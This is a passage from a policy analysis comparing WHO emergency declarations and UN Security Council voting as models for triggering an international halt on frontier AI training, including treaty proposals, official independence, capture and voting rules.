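| Covid-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | Divided, then in favour |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | Majority against, twice |
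| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 | Not consulted until 19 May, then in favour |

By the time of the 2014 declaration, West African countries had reported 1,711 Ebola cases and 932 deaths. The Associated Press later published internal emails showing that WHO staff had discussed a declaration in early June but held back, worried that it would anger the affected governments, harm their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. The epidemic eventually infected more than 28,600 people and killed over 11,000, according to WHO figures in Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency*.

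The Covid-19 committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split roughly in half. Several members thought it too early to declare an emergency, partly because the Regulations offered only the highest level of alarm or none. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited, reconvened the committee on 30 January and declared the emergency that day with its support.

On 21 July 2022, nine members of the committee opposed declaring mpox an emergency and six favoured it. Tedros declared an emergency two days later, when countries had reported more than 16,000 cases, and became the first Director-General to overrule a committee's majority. Cases began to fall within weeks. The fall may be due more to changes in behaviour and to immunity among the people most at risk than to anything WHO said, so it doesn't show whether he or the committee's majority was right.

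The fifth and latest declaration came after Congo confirmed, on 15 May 2026, an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus, for which there was no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the declaration of 17 May, reported eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in one Congolese province. (Another WHO page dates the decision to 16 May.) Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and two travellers with no apparent link to each other had fallen ill in Kampala, Uganda's capital. WHO inferred that the outbreak was probably much larger than detected. It gave its uncertainty about the true number of infections as one reason for calling the event extraordinary, so the lack of good data counted in favour of raising the alarm.

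Tedros consulted both governments and declared the emergency without first convening a committee. According to allAfrica's *Uganda*, he told the World Health Assembly that no Director-General had done this before. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. He also had to decide whether the outbreak was a "pandemic emergency", a new, higher level of alarm, and concluded that it was not.

The quick declaration didn't contain the outbreak. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reports over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths in Congo by 24 November. Daily Sabah reports that infections and deaths rose about twice as fast over the first six months as they did in West Africa, and describes attacks on medical teams, staff unpaid since August and supplies that never reached some hotspots. Nobody can know how much worse a slower declaration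 would have been. The two days in the table are counted from the laboratory confirmation, when there were already hundreds of suspected cases. Most of the delay came before and after Tedros's decision, which took almost no time.

### The criticism of delay and the 2024 amendments

An Independent Panel requested by WHO's member states and chaired by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf reported on Covid-19 in May 2021. It concluded that the outbreak probably already met the legal criteria when the committee first met on 22 January 2020, eight days before the declaration. The Panel blamed the people involved, but it also thought the Regulations held WHO back. It wanted WHO to declare emergencies on a precautionary basis and to publish information without waiting for a government's permission.

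WHO's defenders answer that the alarm came early enough for governments to act on it. On 30 January there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases and no deaths outside China. The Panel's findings partly support this reply, since it called February 2020 a lost month in which most governments waited to see what would happen. Governments that ignored the alarm for a month would probably have ignored it if it had come eight days earlier. But the delay was not trivial, since confirmed cases worldwide rose from 581 on 23 January to 7,818 on 30 January, though some of that increase reflects better testing.

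Many governments acted only after 11 March, when Tedros called Covid-19 a pandemic, a word that then had no legal meaning in the Regulations. From January 2022, states tried to fix this through two parallel negotiations, one to amend the Regulations and one for a new pandemic treaty (Berman 2024). WHO's *Reference document* (2023) lists the governments' proposed amendments alongside a review committee's comments. Some governments wanted to delete "non-binding" from the definition of WHO's recommendations, but the final text kept it. The World Health Assembly adopted a much-reduced package on 1 June 2024, and the amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025.

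The change most relevant to triggers is the new category of pandemic emergency. The Council of the EU's *International Health Regulations (2005)* defines it as a public health emergency of international concern (the existing category) that is caused by a communicable disease and has spread widely to and within many states, or is at high risk of doing so. It must also threaten to overwhelm health systems, threaten substantial social or economic disruption, and require rapid international action across the whole of government. High risk is enough to meet the criteria on spread, health systems and disruption, so the Director-General does not have to wait until the damage has happened.

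The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, arguing that they expanded WHO's authority at the expense of national sovereignty. That argument has limited support in the text, since recommendations remain advice that any government can decline. A better objection is that the amendments added an alert level above the existing one, when members of the 2020 committee had hesitated because there was no lower level to choose.

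The new level also has few automatic consequences. The clearest is in the pandemic treaty that states adopted in 2025, under which participating manufacturers would make about a fifth of their vaccine production available to WHO during a pandemic emergency. That scheme depends on an annex about sharing pathogens and the products developed from them. CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026) reported in May that rich and poor countries still disagreed over the annex and seemed ready to take another year. Governments accepted the new level fairly readily, but then struggled to agree on the terms under which declaring it would oblige anyone to share something. A halt treaty would first have to settle what a declaration obliges its parties to do, and on what terms.

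### Expertise, speed and insulation

The argument for a treaty that lets an official activate a halt is that experts recognise danger better than ambassadors do, one person can decide faster than a council, and an official who answers to no single government can follow the evidence where a government would follow its own interest. WHO's record partly supports each of these claims.

WHO's advisers have often disagreed about matters other than medicine. In June 2019, ten months into the Ebola epidemic in Congo and just after its first deaths in Uganda, the committee declined for the third time to advise a declaration. Its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said there was "really nothing to gain" and potentially a lot to lose, allAfrica reported. The three legal criteria do not include the gains and losses of declaring. Jeremy Farrar, who then led the medical charity Wellcome, thought a declaration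 justified because it would have raised political support and released money. Both men had the expertise to judge the outbreak, but they differed over how governments would respond to an alarm, which is a political question. This supports delegating the finding to experts much more than it supports delegating the activation.

A single official can act quickly, as happened in 2026, but under the same provision of the Regulations the interval has ranged from 2 days to 350. The fast route was open in 2026 because Congo and Uganda agreed. Under WHO's rules, an AI counterpart to the Director-General would have to consult the government of the country where the developer trains its models, and Washington or Beijing might well object. An objection would lead to up to 48 hours of consultation followed by a committee meeting, so a decision would probably take three or four days at best. The attack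 on Hugging Face lasted three days. An AI treaty could drop the duty to consult, or let the official act first and consult afterwards, but the parties would have to want that.

The evidence on whether the Director-General is insulated from political pressure is mixed. The 2014 emails show that the WHO worried about offending its members. In January 2020, Tedros declared an emergency over an outbreak in China, a major member state, though he did so after visiting Beijing and while warmly praising the Chinese response in public. In the same weeks, WHO officials complained in private that China was slow to share data, according to recordings obtained by the Associated Press. An official who depends on a government for information has a reason to be polite to it. The mpox decision in 2022 showed that a Director-General can overrule his experts, but that takes less courage than defying a government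 that funds the WHO.

President Trump gave notice in January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO, and his order cited WHO's handling of Covid-19 and its lack of independence from other member states. Argentina followed. According to CNA, WHO's budget has shrunk by about 21%, or nearly $1 billion, and the United States has not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, which come to around $260 million. An official who seems too close to one of two rivals may lose the other's participation, and in AI those rivals would be the parties that matter most.

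Personal incentives can distort the decision even without government pressure. Suppose an unneeded halt would harm the official's reputation and career by an amount F, and a missed alarm would harm them by M. If she considers only her own interests, she halts when the probability of danger exceeds F / (F + M), which is the activation formula with harm to her in place of harm to the world. The parties might want her to halt at 5%, because they think a missed alarm is 20 times as bad as an unneeded halt. If the two mistakes would hurt her equally, she waits for 50%. If she can share the blame for a missed alarm with her committee and the governments that also failed to act, so that M is only a quarter of F, she waits for 80%. WHO was heavily criticized for overreacting to the mild 2009 swine flu pandemic, which may have made its staff more cautious in 2014.

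The conclusion also needs a fourth premise, that governments will do what the official's declaration calls for. WHO's record is weakest on this point, but it doesn't carry over directly to AI because nobody had to obey WHO. Making declarations binding could leave an AI official either more or less willing to issue them. Each declaration would demand more of the parties, so they would press her harder not to make one. But WHO's committees have hesitated partly for fear that governments would overreact by closing borders that WHO wanted open, and a treaty that fixes what each party must do would at least let the official know what her declaration would set off.

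### Proposals for AI

The most detailed design is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It is separate from the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, also at MIRI, but has the same main compute limits. The draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties, a 15-member Executive Council and a technical staff under a Director-General.

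The agency has two powers that resemble a trigger. Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, the agency can order a pause of a training run, or of a whole class of runs, if its monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the agency considers the runs safe. The article does not specify which organ of the agency holds this power. The trigger is delegated if the Director-General exercises it and discretionary if the Executive Council has to vote. The choice of organ would determine how fast a pause could start and whom a government would lobby to prevent one.

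The second power clearly belongs to the Director-General. Where inaction would pose a security risk, she can change the compute thresholds immediately, without asking anyone. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. In a treaty that already bans large runs, this power lets the thresholds keep up with better algorithms, but in a standby agreement it would be a trigger for the entire halt. If the treaty permitted runs up to 10²⁸ FLOP in normal times, she could cut the limit to 10²⁴ and stop every frontier developer for 30 days. Yudkowsky and Soares would not recommend that use, because they think the situation is already out of hand and advise against steps that merely keep the option of a shutdown open.

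In the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, the network of AI safety institutes in effect decides on a pause and governments carry it out. Someone would still have to define what counts as a finding by the network. The British institute might judge a model too dangerous while the American one, which knows the developer better, does not. If one institute's judgment is enough, the most cautious government controls the trigger. If all must agree, the developer's home government can protect the developer by preventing its own institute from agreeing.

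National institutes are also part of their governments. In June 2025, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its mission towards helping American industry. The 2025 proposal's list includes institutes from Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but none from China. The Chinese government would be very unlikely to accept a pause based on that group's judgment.

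*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, also proposes building on the institutes, but at the national level first. It argues that binding global rules may be possible only after an AI crisis, and that the governments that have prepared will shape them. It recommends giving the institutes formal mandates for crisis response instead of purely advisory roles. Governments would fund this and establish emergency decision powers with predefined trigger conditions, "subject to democratic accountability". The paper also recommends ready-made treaty texts and technical tools such as model shutdown protocols. An institute that has already handled a national emergency would be a more credible member of a network than one that has only published test results, although these measures would not themselves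 create an international trigger.

A weaker form of delegation is already law in the European Union. The AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level. Unlike WHO's committees, the panel doesn't have to wait to be convened. After an alert, the Commission may, but need not, demand documents, test the model and, if it finds a serious risk, require the company to restrict or withdraw it. Its power covers what companies offer on the European market, so training could continue elsewhere even if a model were withdrawn from that market.

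| Proposal or law | Who makes the finding | Who decides on the halt | What would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, pause order | The agency, from its monitoring | The agency (organ not named) | One training run or a class of runs |
| If Anyone Builds It, emergency threshold change | The Director-General | The Director-General, for 30 days | All runs above the new limit |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A network of AI safety institutes | The institutes, with governments bound to carry it out | Development of the model in question |
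| Wilkinson and colleagues | National institutes | National authorities, on conditions set beforehand | Whatever national law provides for |
| EU AI Act | The scientific panel or the Commission | The Commission | Supply of the model in the EU |

Amodei's proposed waiting period, which an agency could extend, would delegate only the power to prolong a delay.

All of these depend on experts who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and here an AI official would start far behind WHO. A laboratory can confirm a virus from a blood sample, but Scholefield and colleagues describe the evaluation of AI models as an immature science and quote Britain's institute, which accepts that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still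 be unable to help anyone build a weapon. Righetti would therefore prefer tests whose results would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts can make a pathogen with a model's help, though such trials take weeks or months. Miotti and Wasil, by contrast, want developers to prove that a model is safe. Under that rule, an official could order a halt when in doubt, much as WHO treated its own uncertainty as a reason to act in May 2026.

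### Access to company and intelligence data

The WHO Director-General can act only on known outbreaks, and WHO depends on governments that may prefer not to report them. The draft treaty would give its agency considerably more information. Before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP started, the government concerned would have to report it, hand over the training code with an estimate of the compute, and let agency staff examine the data under supervision. The agency could then request checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and test the model before the run ended, when a halt does the most good.

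It is doubtful that states would accept this. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. They also note that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. Anthropic withheld key evidence even from METR. An international inspector whose colleagues included people from a rival state would probably get less, unless the treaty required access and penalized refusal.

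An AI agency could reduce this dependence in two ways. First, it could have a power like WHO's right to act on press reports and demand an answer within 24 hours. It could accept reports from company employees, customers and independent researchers, and a developer that failed to answer in time would face a presumption against it. Second, it could use intelligence from governments. In 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, used American satellite photographs of a North Korean site to press for a special inspection. In 2003, the IAEA found that documents the United States had given it on Iraq's supposed purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. An AI agency would need staff who could tell a real warning, like the first, from a false one, like the second, and logs or chip records of its own to check claims against.

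### Appointment, money and dismissal

In the draft treaty, the Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall her, in both cases by a two-thirds majority. The Council would have five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. If all 15 vote, ten votes are needed to appoint or dismiss her, and any six members can block either decision. China and the United States would need other members' votes to appoint her or prevent her dismissal. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the council would start with only those two countries, so she would presumably need the approval of both. She would start with the trust of both governments, but either might refuse to reappoint her.

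The possibility of a second term is itself a weakness, because an official who wants one has to please the voters. WHO's Director-General has the same incentive, and the Independent Panel recommended replacing the renewable five-year term with a single seven-year term. An AI treaty could adopt this reform with little downside, but it would not protect an official from governments that want to remove her before her term ends.

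The annotations to the draft treaty cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent for the treaty's agency. In 2002 that organisation's members dismissed its director, José Bustani, whom they had re-elected unanimously two years earlier. They voted 48 to 7 at a special session, with 43 abstentions. The United States had accused him of mismanagement, but Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty and so open it to inspection. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not return to the post.

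Pressure does not always succeed. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA head whose inspectors had reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, but it found little support and gave way. Bustani was easier to remove because nearly half the members who took part abstained and only votes cast counted. The draft treaty leaves open whether its two-thirds majority is of all 15 council members or only of those who vote. If it is only of those who vote and just ten attend, seven can dismiss the Director-General, and fewer can do so if some of the ten abstain. To protect the official, the treaty could require ten votes in every case and a finding of misconduct by an independent tribunal.

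Governments can also control the agency less openly, through its funding. The draft treaty would fund the regular budget from compulsory contributions, on a scale derived from the UN's, and allow voluntary money only for extras such as safety research. This is sounder than WHO's funding, which comes mostly from voluntary contributions that donors can earmark. But the United States pays 22% and China about 20% on the UN's current scale, so if either withheld its contribution in a dispute, the agency would lose about a fifth of its income, unless the treaty set a lower ceiling on each member's share. The parties could pay several years in advance into a fund that no single member can freeze. They might refuse because the fund would do what it is meant to do, which is to stop them from cutting off money to the agency that inspects them.

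### Capture

An official can also come to serve the interests of those she is supposed to regulate, without any threat or bribe. WHO was suspected of this after it declared swine flu a pandemic in June 2009. The declaration triggered contracts that committed several European governments to buy vaccine. The pandemic was milder than feared, and governments were left with stocks they didn't need. In 2010, the *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had also done paid work for drug companies. WHO had kept the names of its Emergency Committee secret to shield the members from pressure, so outsiders could not check them for conflicts of interest. An independent review found in 2011 that commercial interests had not influenced the decisions, but it criticised the secrecy. WHO now publishes the names.

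Those purchase contracts resemble a standby agreement because their terms were fixed in advance and took effect only when an official made a declaration. Once a declaration moves money, anyone who stands to gain or lose has a reason to influence it. A binding AI halt would create the same incentive on a much larger scale, but the pressure would mostly be against a declaration, since AI companies would lose money from it, unlike the vaccine makers.

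An AI agency would find it particularly hard to recruit experts without conflicts of interest. Many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to judge them work at the companies that build them, used to work there or own shares in them. The agency could require staff to sell their shares and to wait some years before joining a developer, but such strict rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates. An agency that hired mainly from organisations committed to stopping AI could be captured by the other side, and might see a worrying sign in every test. Splitting the committee between people who have built such models and people who have spent their careers finding their flaws would help somewhat, though WHO's mpox vote suggests that a divided committee leaves the decision to the official.

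### Constraints on the official

Le Pogam's complaint that Amodei wants to align AI but not the officials who would control it also applies to the draft treaty. The treaty defines a networked chip cluster by the bandwidth between its computers, 25 gigabits a second, but it does not define "worrisome", even though a whole class of training runs could be stopped on that ground. It sets no date by which a pause order must end. The agency can also delay runs without issuing an order. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. A government can appeal against an excessive delay to the Council or to the Director, whose own staff may be causing it.

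Yudkowsky and Soares call the draft illustrative and would leave many details to annexes, which is a fair answer to the objection about missing definitions. They also constrain the official. She has a fixed term, the Council can recall her, and her emergency changes lapse after 30 days. Exempting an activity from the limits takes a two-thirds vote of the Council as well as her judgement that it is safe. A more general reply is that the executives of a few companies already hold this power. They decide whether to train and release a dangerous model, and no other country has any say in their appointment. An official with a fixed term and a published mandate would be an improvement by comparison.

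A corrupt official could abuse the power even though it only lets her stop things, because stopping one side helps the other. She could define a "class of runs" so that it covered every American project and no Chinese one, or the reverse. She could also approve an exemption that should have failed. This would be harder to notice, because everyone sees a halt, while an exemption may look like a technical decision about medical software. The treaty could require every pause order to apply to all parties on the same terms and to come with published reasons. For exemptions, it could let any party send its own inspectors to the project.

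Checks on the official can weaken the delegated trigger. Recall, budget control and short terms make her answerable, but a government that dislikes a finding can also use them to put pressure on her. Chatham House's condition of democratic accountability is easier to meet inside one country, where voters can remove the minister who answers for an institute, than in an agency whose members include governments that hold no free elections. The 30-day limit avoids part of this conflict because it restricts the official's power without threatening her job. It ends a halt based on weak evidence after a month, but it also ends a well-founded one if the Council is hostile.

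## Activation by political vote: the Security Council and AI

Unlike a WHO declaration, a UN Security Council decision can bind all 193 UN members. In theory, the Council could already order a halt to AI training without a new treaty. A standby agreement could also make a Council vote the trigger for its dormant obligations.

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, elects the other ten to two-year terms.

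### What Article 39 allows

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and then decides how to respond. The determination corresponds to the finding in a halt treaty, and the decision on how to respond corresponds to activating the halt. The same fifteen governments make both decisions, usually in a single resolution.

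A resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. An abstention does not count as a veto, a practice that the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971, so the United States or China could let a halt pass without endorsing it. The Charter makes the parties to a dispute abstain when the Council proposes a peaceful settlement, but not when it acts under Article 39, so a member with a stake in a halt may still vote on it.

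Once it has made a determination, the Council can interrupt trade and communications (Article 41) or authorize force (Article 42). Members must carry out its decisions, and the Charter takes priority over their other treaties. The Council can first order provisional measures under Article 40 to keep the situation from getting worse while it considers the case. A short pause on training while experts examine a model would fit that article well.

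Most sanctions target a particular country, but the Council has also imposed duties on all states. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it required every state to make financing terrorism a crime. In April 2004 it required every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. A worldwide ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP could take the same form. Several governments objected in 2004 that the Council was making law for the world without a mandate, and they would have stronger grounds for that objection if it shut down an industry.

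Article 39 of the Charter does not define "threat to the peace". The Council has applied the term case by case, including to white minority rule in Southern Rhodesia, to terrorism and to an epidemic. It could therefore legally call a training run a threat before anyone came to harm. In legal terms, Article 39 is a standard whose meaning is settled almost entirely by the Council's vote. A developer planning a run could not work out beforehand whether the Council would object, because that would depend on what its fifteen member governments wanted at the time.

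### From the same day to five months

The table counts days from the invasion in the three wars, and from WHO's declaration of an emergency in the two epidemics.

| Case | Starting date | Council vote | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 25 June 1950 | 25 June 1950 | 0 | Found a breach of the peace |
| Kuwait | 2 August 1990 | 2 August 1990 | 0 | Found a breach of the peace, demanded withdrawal |
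| Ebola | 8 August 2014 | 18 September 2014 | 41 | Found a threat to the peace, asked states to help |
| Covid-19 | 30 January 2020 | 1 July 2020 | 153 | Demanded ceasefires in armed conflicts |
| Ukraine | 24 February 2022 | 25 February 2022 | 1 | Draft failed on Russia's veto |

The Council acted quickly over Korea because the Soviet delegate was not there to veto. He had stayed away since January 1950 in protest at the government in Taiwan holding China's seat. Two days after its first vote, the Council recommended that members help South Korea repel the attack. After the delegate returned on 1 August, the Council could do little more about the war.

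The Soviet Union and the United States were on the same side over Kuwait. The Council demanded Iraq's withdrawal on the day of the invasion, imposed trade sanctions four days later, and on 29 November authorized force if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991.

The Security Council passed the Ebola resolution unanimously, and in it called an outbreak of disease a threat to international peace for the first time. But the resolution imposed no sanctions. The Council asked governments to lift travel restrictions and to send doctors, money and equipment, and few of them had reason to oppose these requests.

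The Covid-19 resolution is the closest match for AI, because the obstacle was a quarrel between the United States and China over who was to blame. They argued for months over whether the text should mention WHO, which President Trump was preparing to leave, and the version that passed did not mention it. The Council said only that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace, and its demands concerned wars, not the virus.

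Russia vetoed the Ukraine draft resolution, which deplored the invasion, while it held the Council's rotating presidency. Eleven members voted for it, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

Five cases can't establish much, but the procedure was nearly identical in all of them, and the interval ran from hours to five months depending on whether the permanent members agreed. The fast cases were also easy to judge, because it takes no expertise to see tanks crossing a border. With AI the Council would need technical evidence, and the governments best placed to supply it have a stake in the decision. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the Council intelligence on Iraq's weapons programmes, much of which turned out to be wrong. The Council did not authorize the invasion that followed, so its members' doubts protected against a false finding,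 but they would have the same doubts about a true one.

### Two vetoes

The main difficulty for AI is that the United States and China host the leading developers, and each holds a veto. Either could therefore block a resolution to stop its own developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States or DeepSeek in China.

Under the activation formula, each government has its own threshold, C/(C + L). If all the governments accept the same evidence, the Council cannot act until the probability of danger passes the threshold of the most reluctant permanent member. Four of the five might want a halt at 10%, but if the fifth would wait until 60%, the Council's threshold is 60%.

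Defenders of the veto have a good point that it does little harm when the United States opposes a halt, because American data centres would keep running whatever the Council decided. But governments sometimes obey decisions they dislike, and a veto spares them from having to choose between obeying and openly defying the rest of the world. The defenders' argument also doesn't apply to Britain, France and Russia. Russia trains no leading models, yet it could hold up a halt that the United States and China both wanted until it got something in return, such as relief from sanctions. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies make chips or the machines that print them, have no veto. Changing which countries have one would require an amendment to the Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

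The two governments could plausibly vote together if the danger came from someone else. All five permanent members had the same interest in 2004, when the resolution on weapons targeted terrorists and smugglers. A halt directed at a small state's data centre, or at groups fine-tuning a stolen model, might pass within days. The Council could then activate a halt against any developers except the most advanced ones.

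### Going round the veto

The General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution on 3 November 1950, three months after the Soviet delegate returned to the Security Council. If a veto keeps the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, the resolution lets the Assembly meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours and recommend collective measures. Any nine Council members can call the session, as can a majority of all UN members. The veto doesn't apply to the Council's vote because it is procedural.

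The Security Council can refer a vetoed matter to the General Assembly quickly. Two days after Russia vetoed the Ukraine draft, eleven Council members voted to do so, and on 2 March 2022 the Assembly demanded Russia's withdrawal by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Russia did not withdraw. The Assembly can only make recommendations, so if it asked a government to stop its own companies' training runs, the request would be no more binding than WHO's advice on border closures.

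A General Assembly recommendation might carry more weight with suppliers. In May 1951, when the Security Council was deadlocked over China's part in the Korean War, the Assembly recommended an embargo on arms, petroleum and other strategic goods to China and North Korea. A similar recommendation on AI chips and chip-printing machines would give the Dutch or Japanese government a reason it could defend at home for refusing exports. Such an embargo would not affect chips that developers already own. Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, is not a UN member, so the Assembly could address its government only indirectly.

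### Whether only a vote can carry a halt

Some people who accept all this still think a halt must wait for a vote, even a slow one. Their argument has three premises.

1. A halt works only if states enforce it on their own territory.
2. A state will not enforce a halt that it did not choose.
3. A state chooses a halt only by voting for it when the case arises.
4. So only a vote can activate a halt that will hold.

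The premise about enforcement is the strongest. The UN has no police force of its own, the chips are in private buildings under national law, and inspectors need visas. The premise is slightly overstated, because the few states that control chip production could slow everyone else down by refusing to sell them chips, though they could not switch off chips they had already sold.

The Council's history is evidence against the claim that states enforce only what they chose. In any vote, 178 of the 193 UN members have no say. Turkey had no seat in August 1990, yet the day after the Council imposed sanctions on Iraq, it closed the pipeline that carried Iraqi oil across its territory, at considerable cost. The United States was pressing it to do so, and allies promised compensation. The case therefore shows that a state can be brought to enforce a decision it had no part in, but not that it will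 do so out of respect for the Council.

A vote in favour does not guarantee enforcement. Russia and China voted for several rounds of sanctions on North Korea in 2017. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions, after the panel had begun investigating North Korean arms supplies to Russia. A government can change its position after it votes, and a halt that lasted years would have to survive changes of government in every country that mattered.

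The claim about timing is the most doubtful, because a state also makes a choice when it ratifies a standby agreement. The oil treaty's members made such a choice in 1974, though a supporter of votes can point out that they never acted on it.

Despite these objections, no halt will hold without the cooperation of the United States and China, so any trigger has to be one that both governments will act on. That is a reason to seek their consent in some form, but it does not show that the other thirteen members of the Council must also vote, or that the two governments must consent at the moment the halt is activated.

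There is also a democratic argument for votes. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI telling the Council's AI session in September 2026 that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and that accountable governments should shape them. A Council vote puts the decision with governments, but several of the governments that instruct the Council's ambassadors hold no free elections, and the five permanent members owe their seats to the outcome of the Second World War.

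### Other ways to vote

A treaty could bypass the Security Council and leave activation to its own members. The voting rule would then determine who can block a halt. Consider a hypothetical treaty with five parties, whose votes are either equal or weighted by their AI compute. The weighted votes in this example are 50 for the United States, 25 for China, 15 for the European Union, 6 for Japan and 4 for Britain.

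Suppose also that the European Union wants a halt once the probability of danger reaches 10%, Britain at 15% and Japan at 20%. Of the two big powers, the eager one wants a halt at 5% and the reluctant one at 60%. The last two columns of the table show the probability at which a halt passes.

| Votes needed for a halt | Smallest groups that can block it | Halt passes if the US is reluctant | Halt passes if China is reluctant |
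|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 parties | Any three | 15% | 15% |
| 4 of 5 parties | Any two | 20% | 20% |
| All 5 parties | Any one | 60% | 60% |
| 67 of 100 weighted votes | The US; China and the EU; China, Japan and Britain | 60% | 15% |
| 80 of 100 weighted votes | The US; China; the EU and Japan | 60% | 60% |
| The US and China jointly | The US; China | 60% | 60% |

If each party has one vote and a halt needs three, it passes once the third most willing party is persuaded. The European Union, Britain and Japan, with a quarter of the compute between them, could then stop American and Chinese training. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to join on those terms, or to stay after losing such a vote.

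Weighted votes can look neutral while favouring one side. If a halt needs 67 votes, the United States can block it alone and China can't, so a halt that only the United States resists waits for 60%, while one that only China resists passes at 15%. China would presumably insist on a bar of at least 76, so that it could block a halt too. The International Monetary Fund similarly requires 85% of the votes for its biggest decisions, which lets the United States block them alone with its share of about 16.5%. Weighting by compute could also let a state gain votes by building the clusters that the treaty is meant to restrain.

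The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, is the most useful precedent for a binding vote among the parties. They can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. The decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it, six months after official notice. The original rule instead required the two-thirds to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals, which is similar to weighting votes by compute. In practice the parties have acted by consensus, so nobody knows how a large country would behave after losing a vote. Six months' notice would also be far too long for AI, but a halt treaty could usefully adapt the double majority by requiring the support of most states with large clusters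 and most states without them.

Conferences where countries have equal votes are also open to influence. In November 1990 Yemen voted against the use of force in Kuwait, and the United States then stopped about $70 million in aid. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59% on average while it held an elected seat on the Council, and by more in years when the Council mattered most. Votes from countries with no data centres would probably be the cheapest to buy, because those countries would lose least from a halt. Some of them would want a halt without any payment.

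A joint decision by Washington and Beijing, the two founding members of Scher and colleagues' council, avoids most of this, and the two leaders could settle it by telephone. But each could veto a halt, even when its own developer was the source of the danger. The decision would also become part of a larger bargain, in which either side might offer or refuse a halt to gain concessions on tariffs or chips. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, with China's exports of rare earths still in dispute.

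Other countries would have to accept a decision they had no part in. Many might not mind a halt that stopped only American and Chinese laboratories, but they would object if it also stopped their own, especially if the United States and China used it to keep newcomers out.

### The Council's AI session

The Council has discussed AI since 2023 but has never made an Article 39 determination about it. On 23 September 2026 the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired a session at which Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called the dangers "real and imminent" and the threat unprecedented.

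None of the executives' recorded proposals would have the Council stop anything. Amodei told members that AI was the most important security issue in the world, according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026). His proposals were modest by comparison. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) lists narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with better evaluation systems and common standards for testing models. He also wanted international reporting of serious incidents. Delangue, whose company was the victim of the July attack, warned against decisions driven by fear and said the biggest risk was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI.

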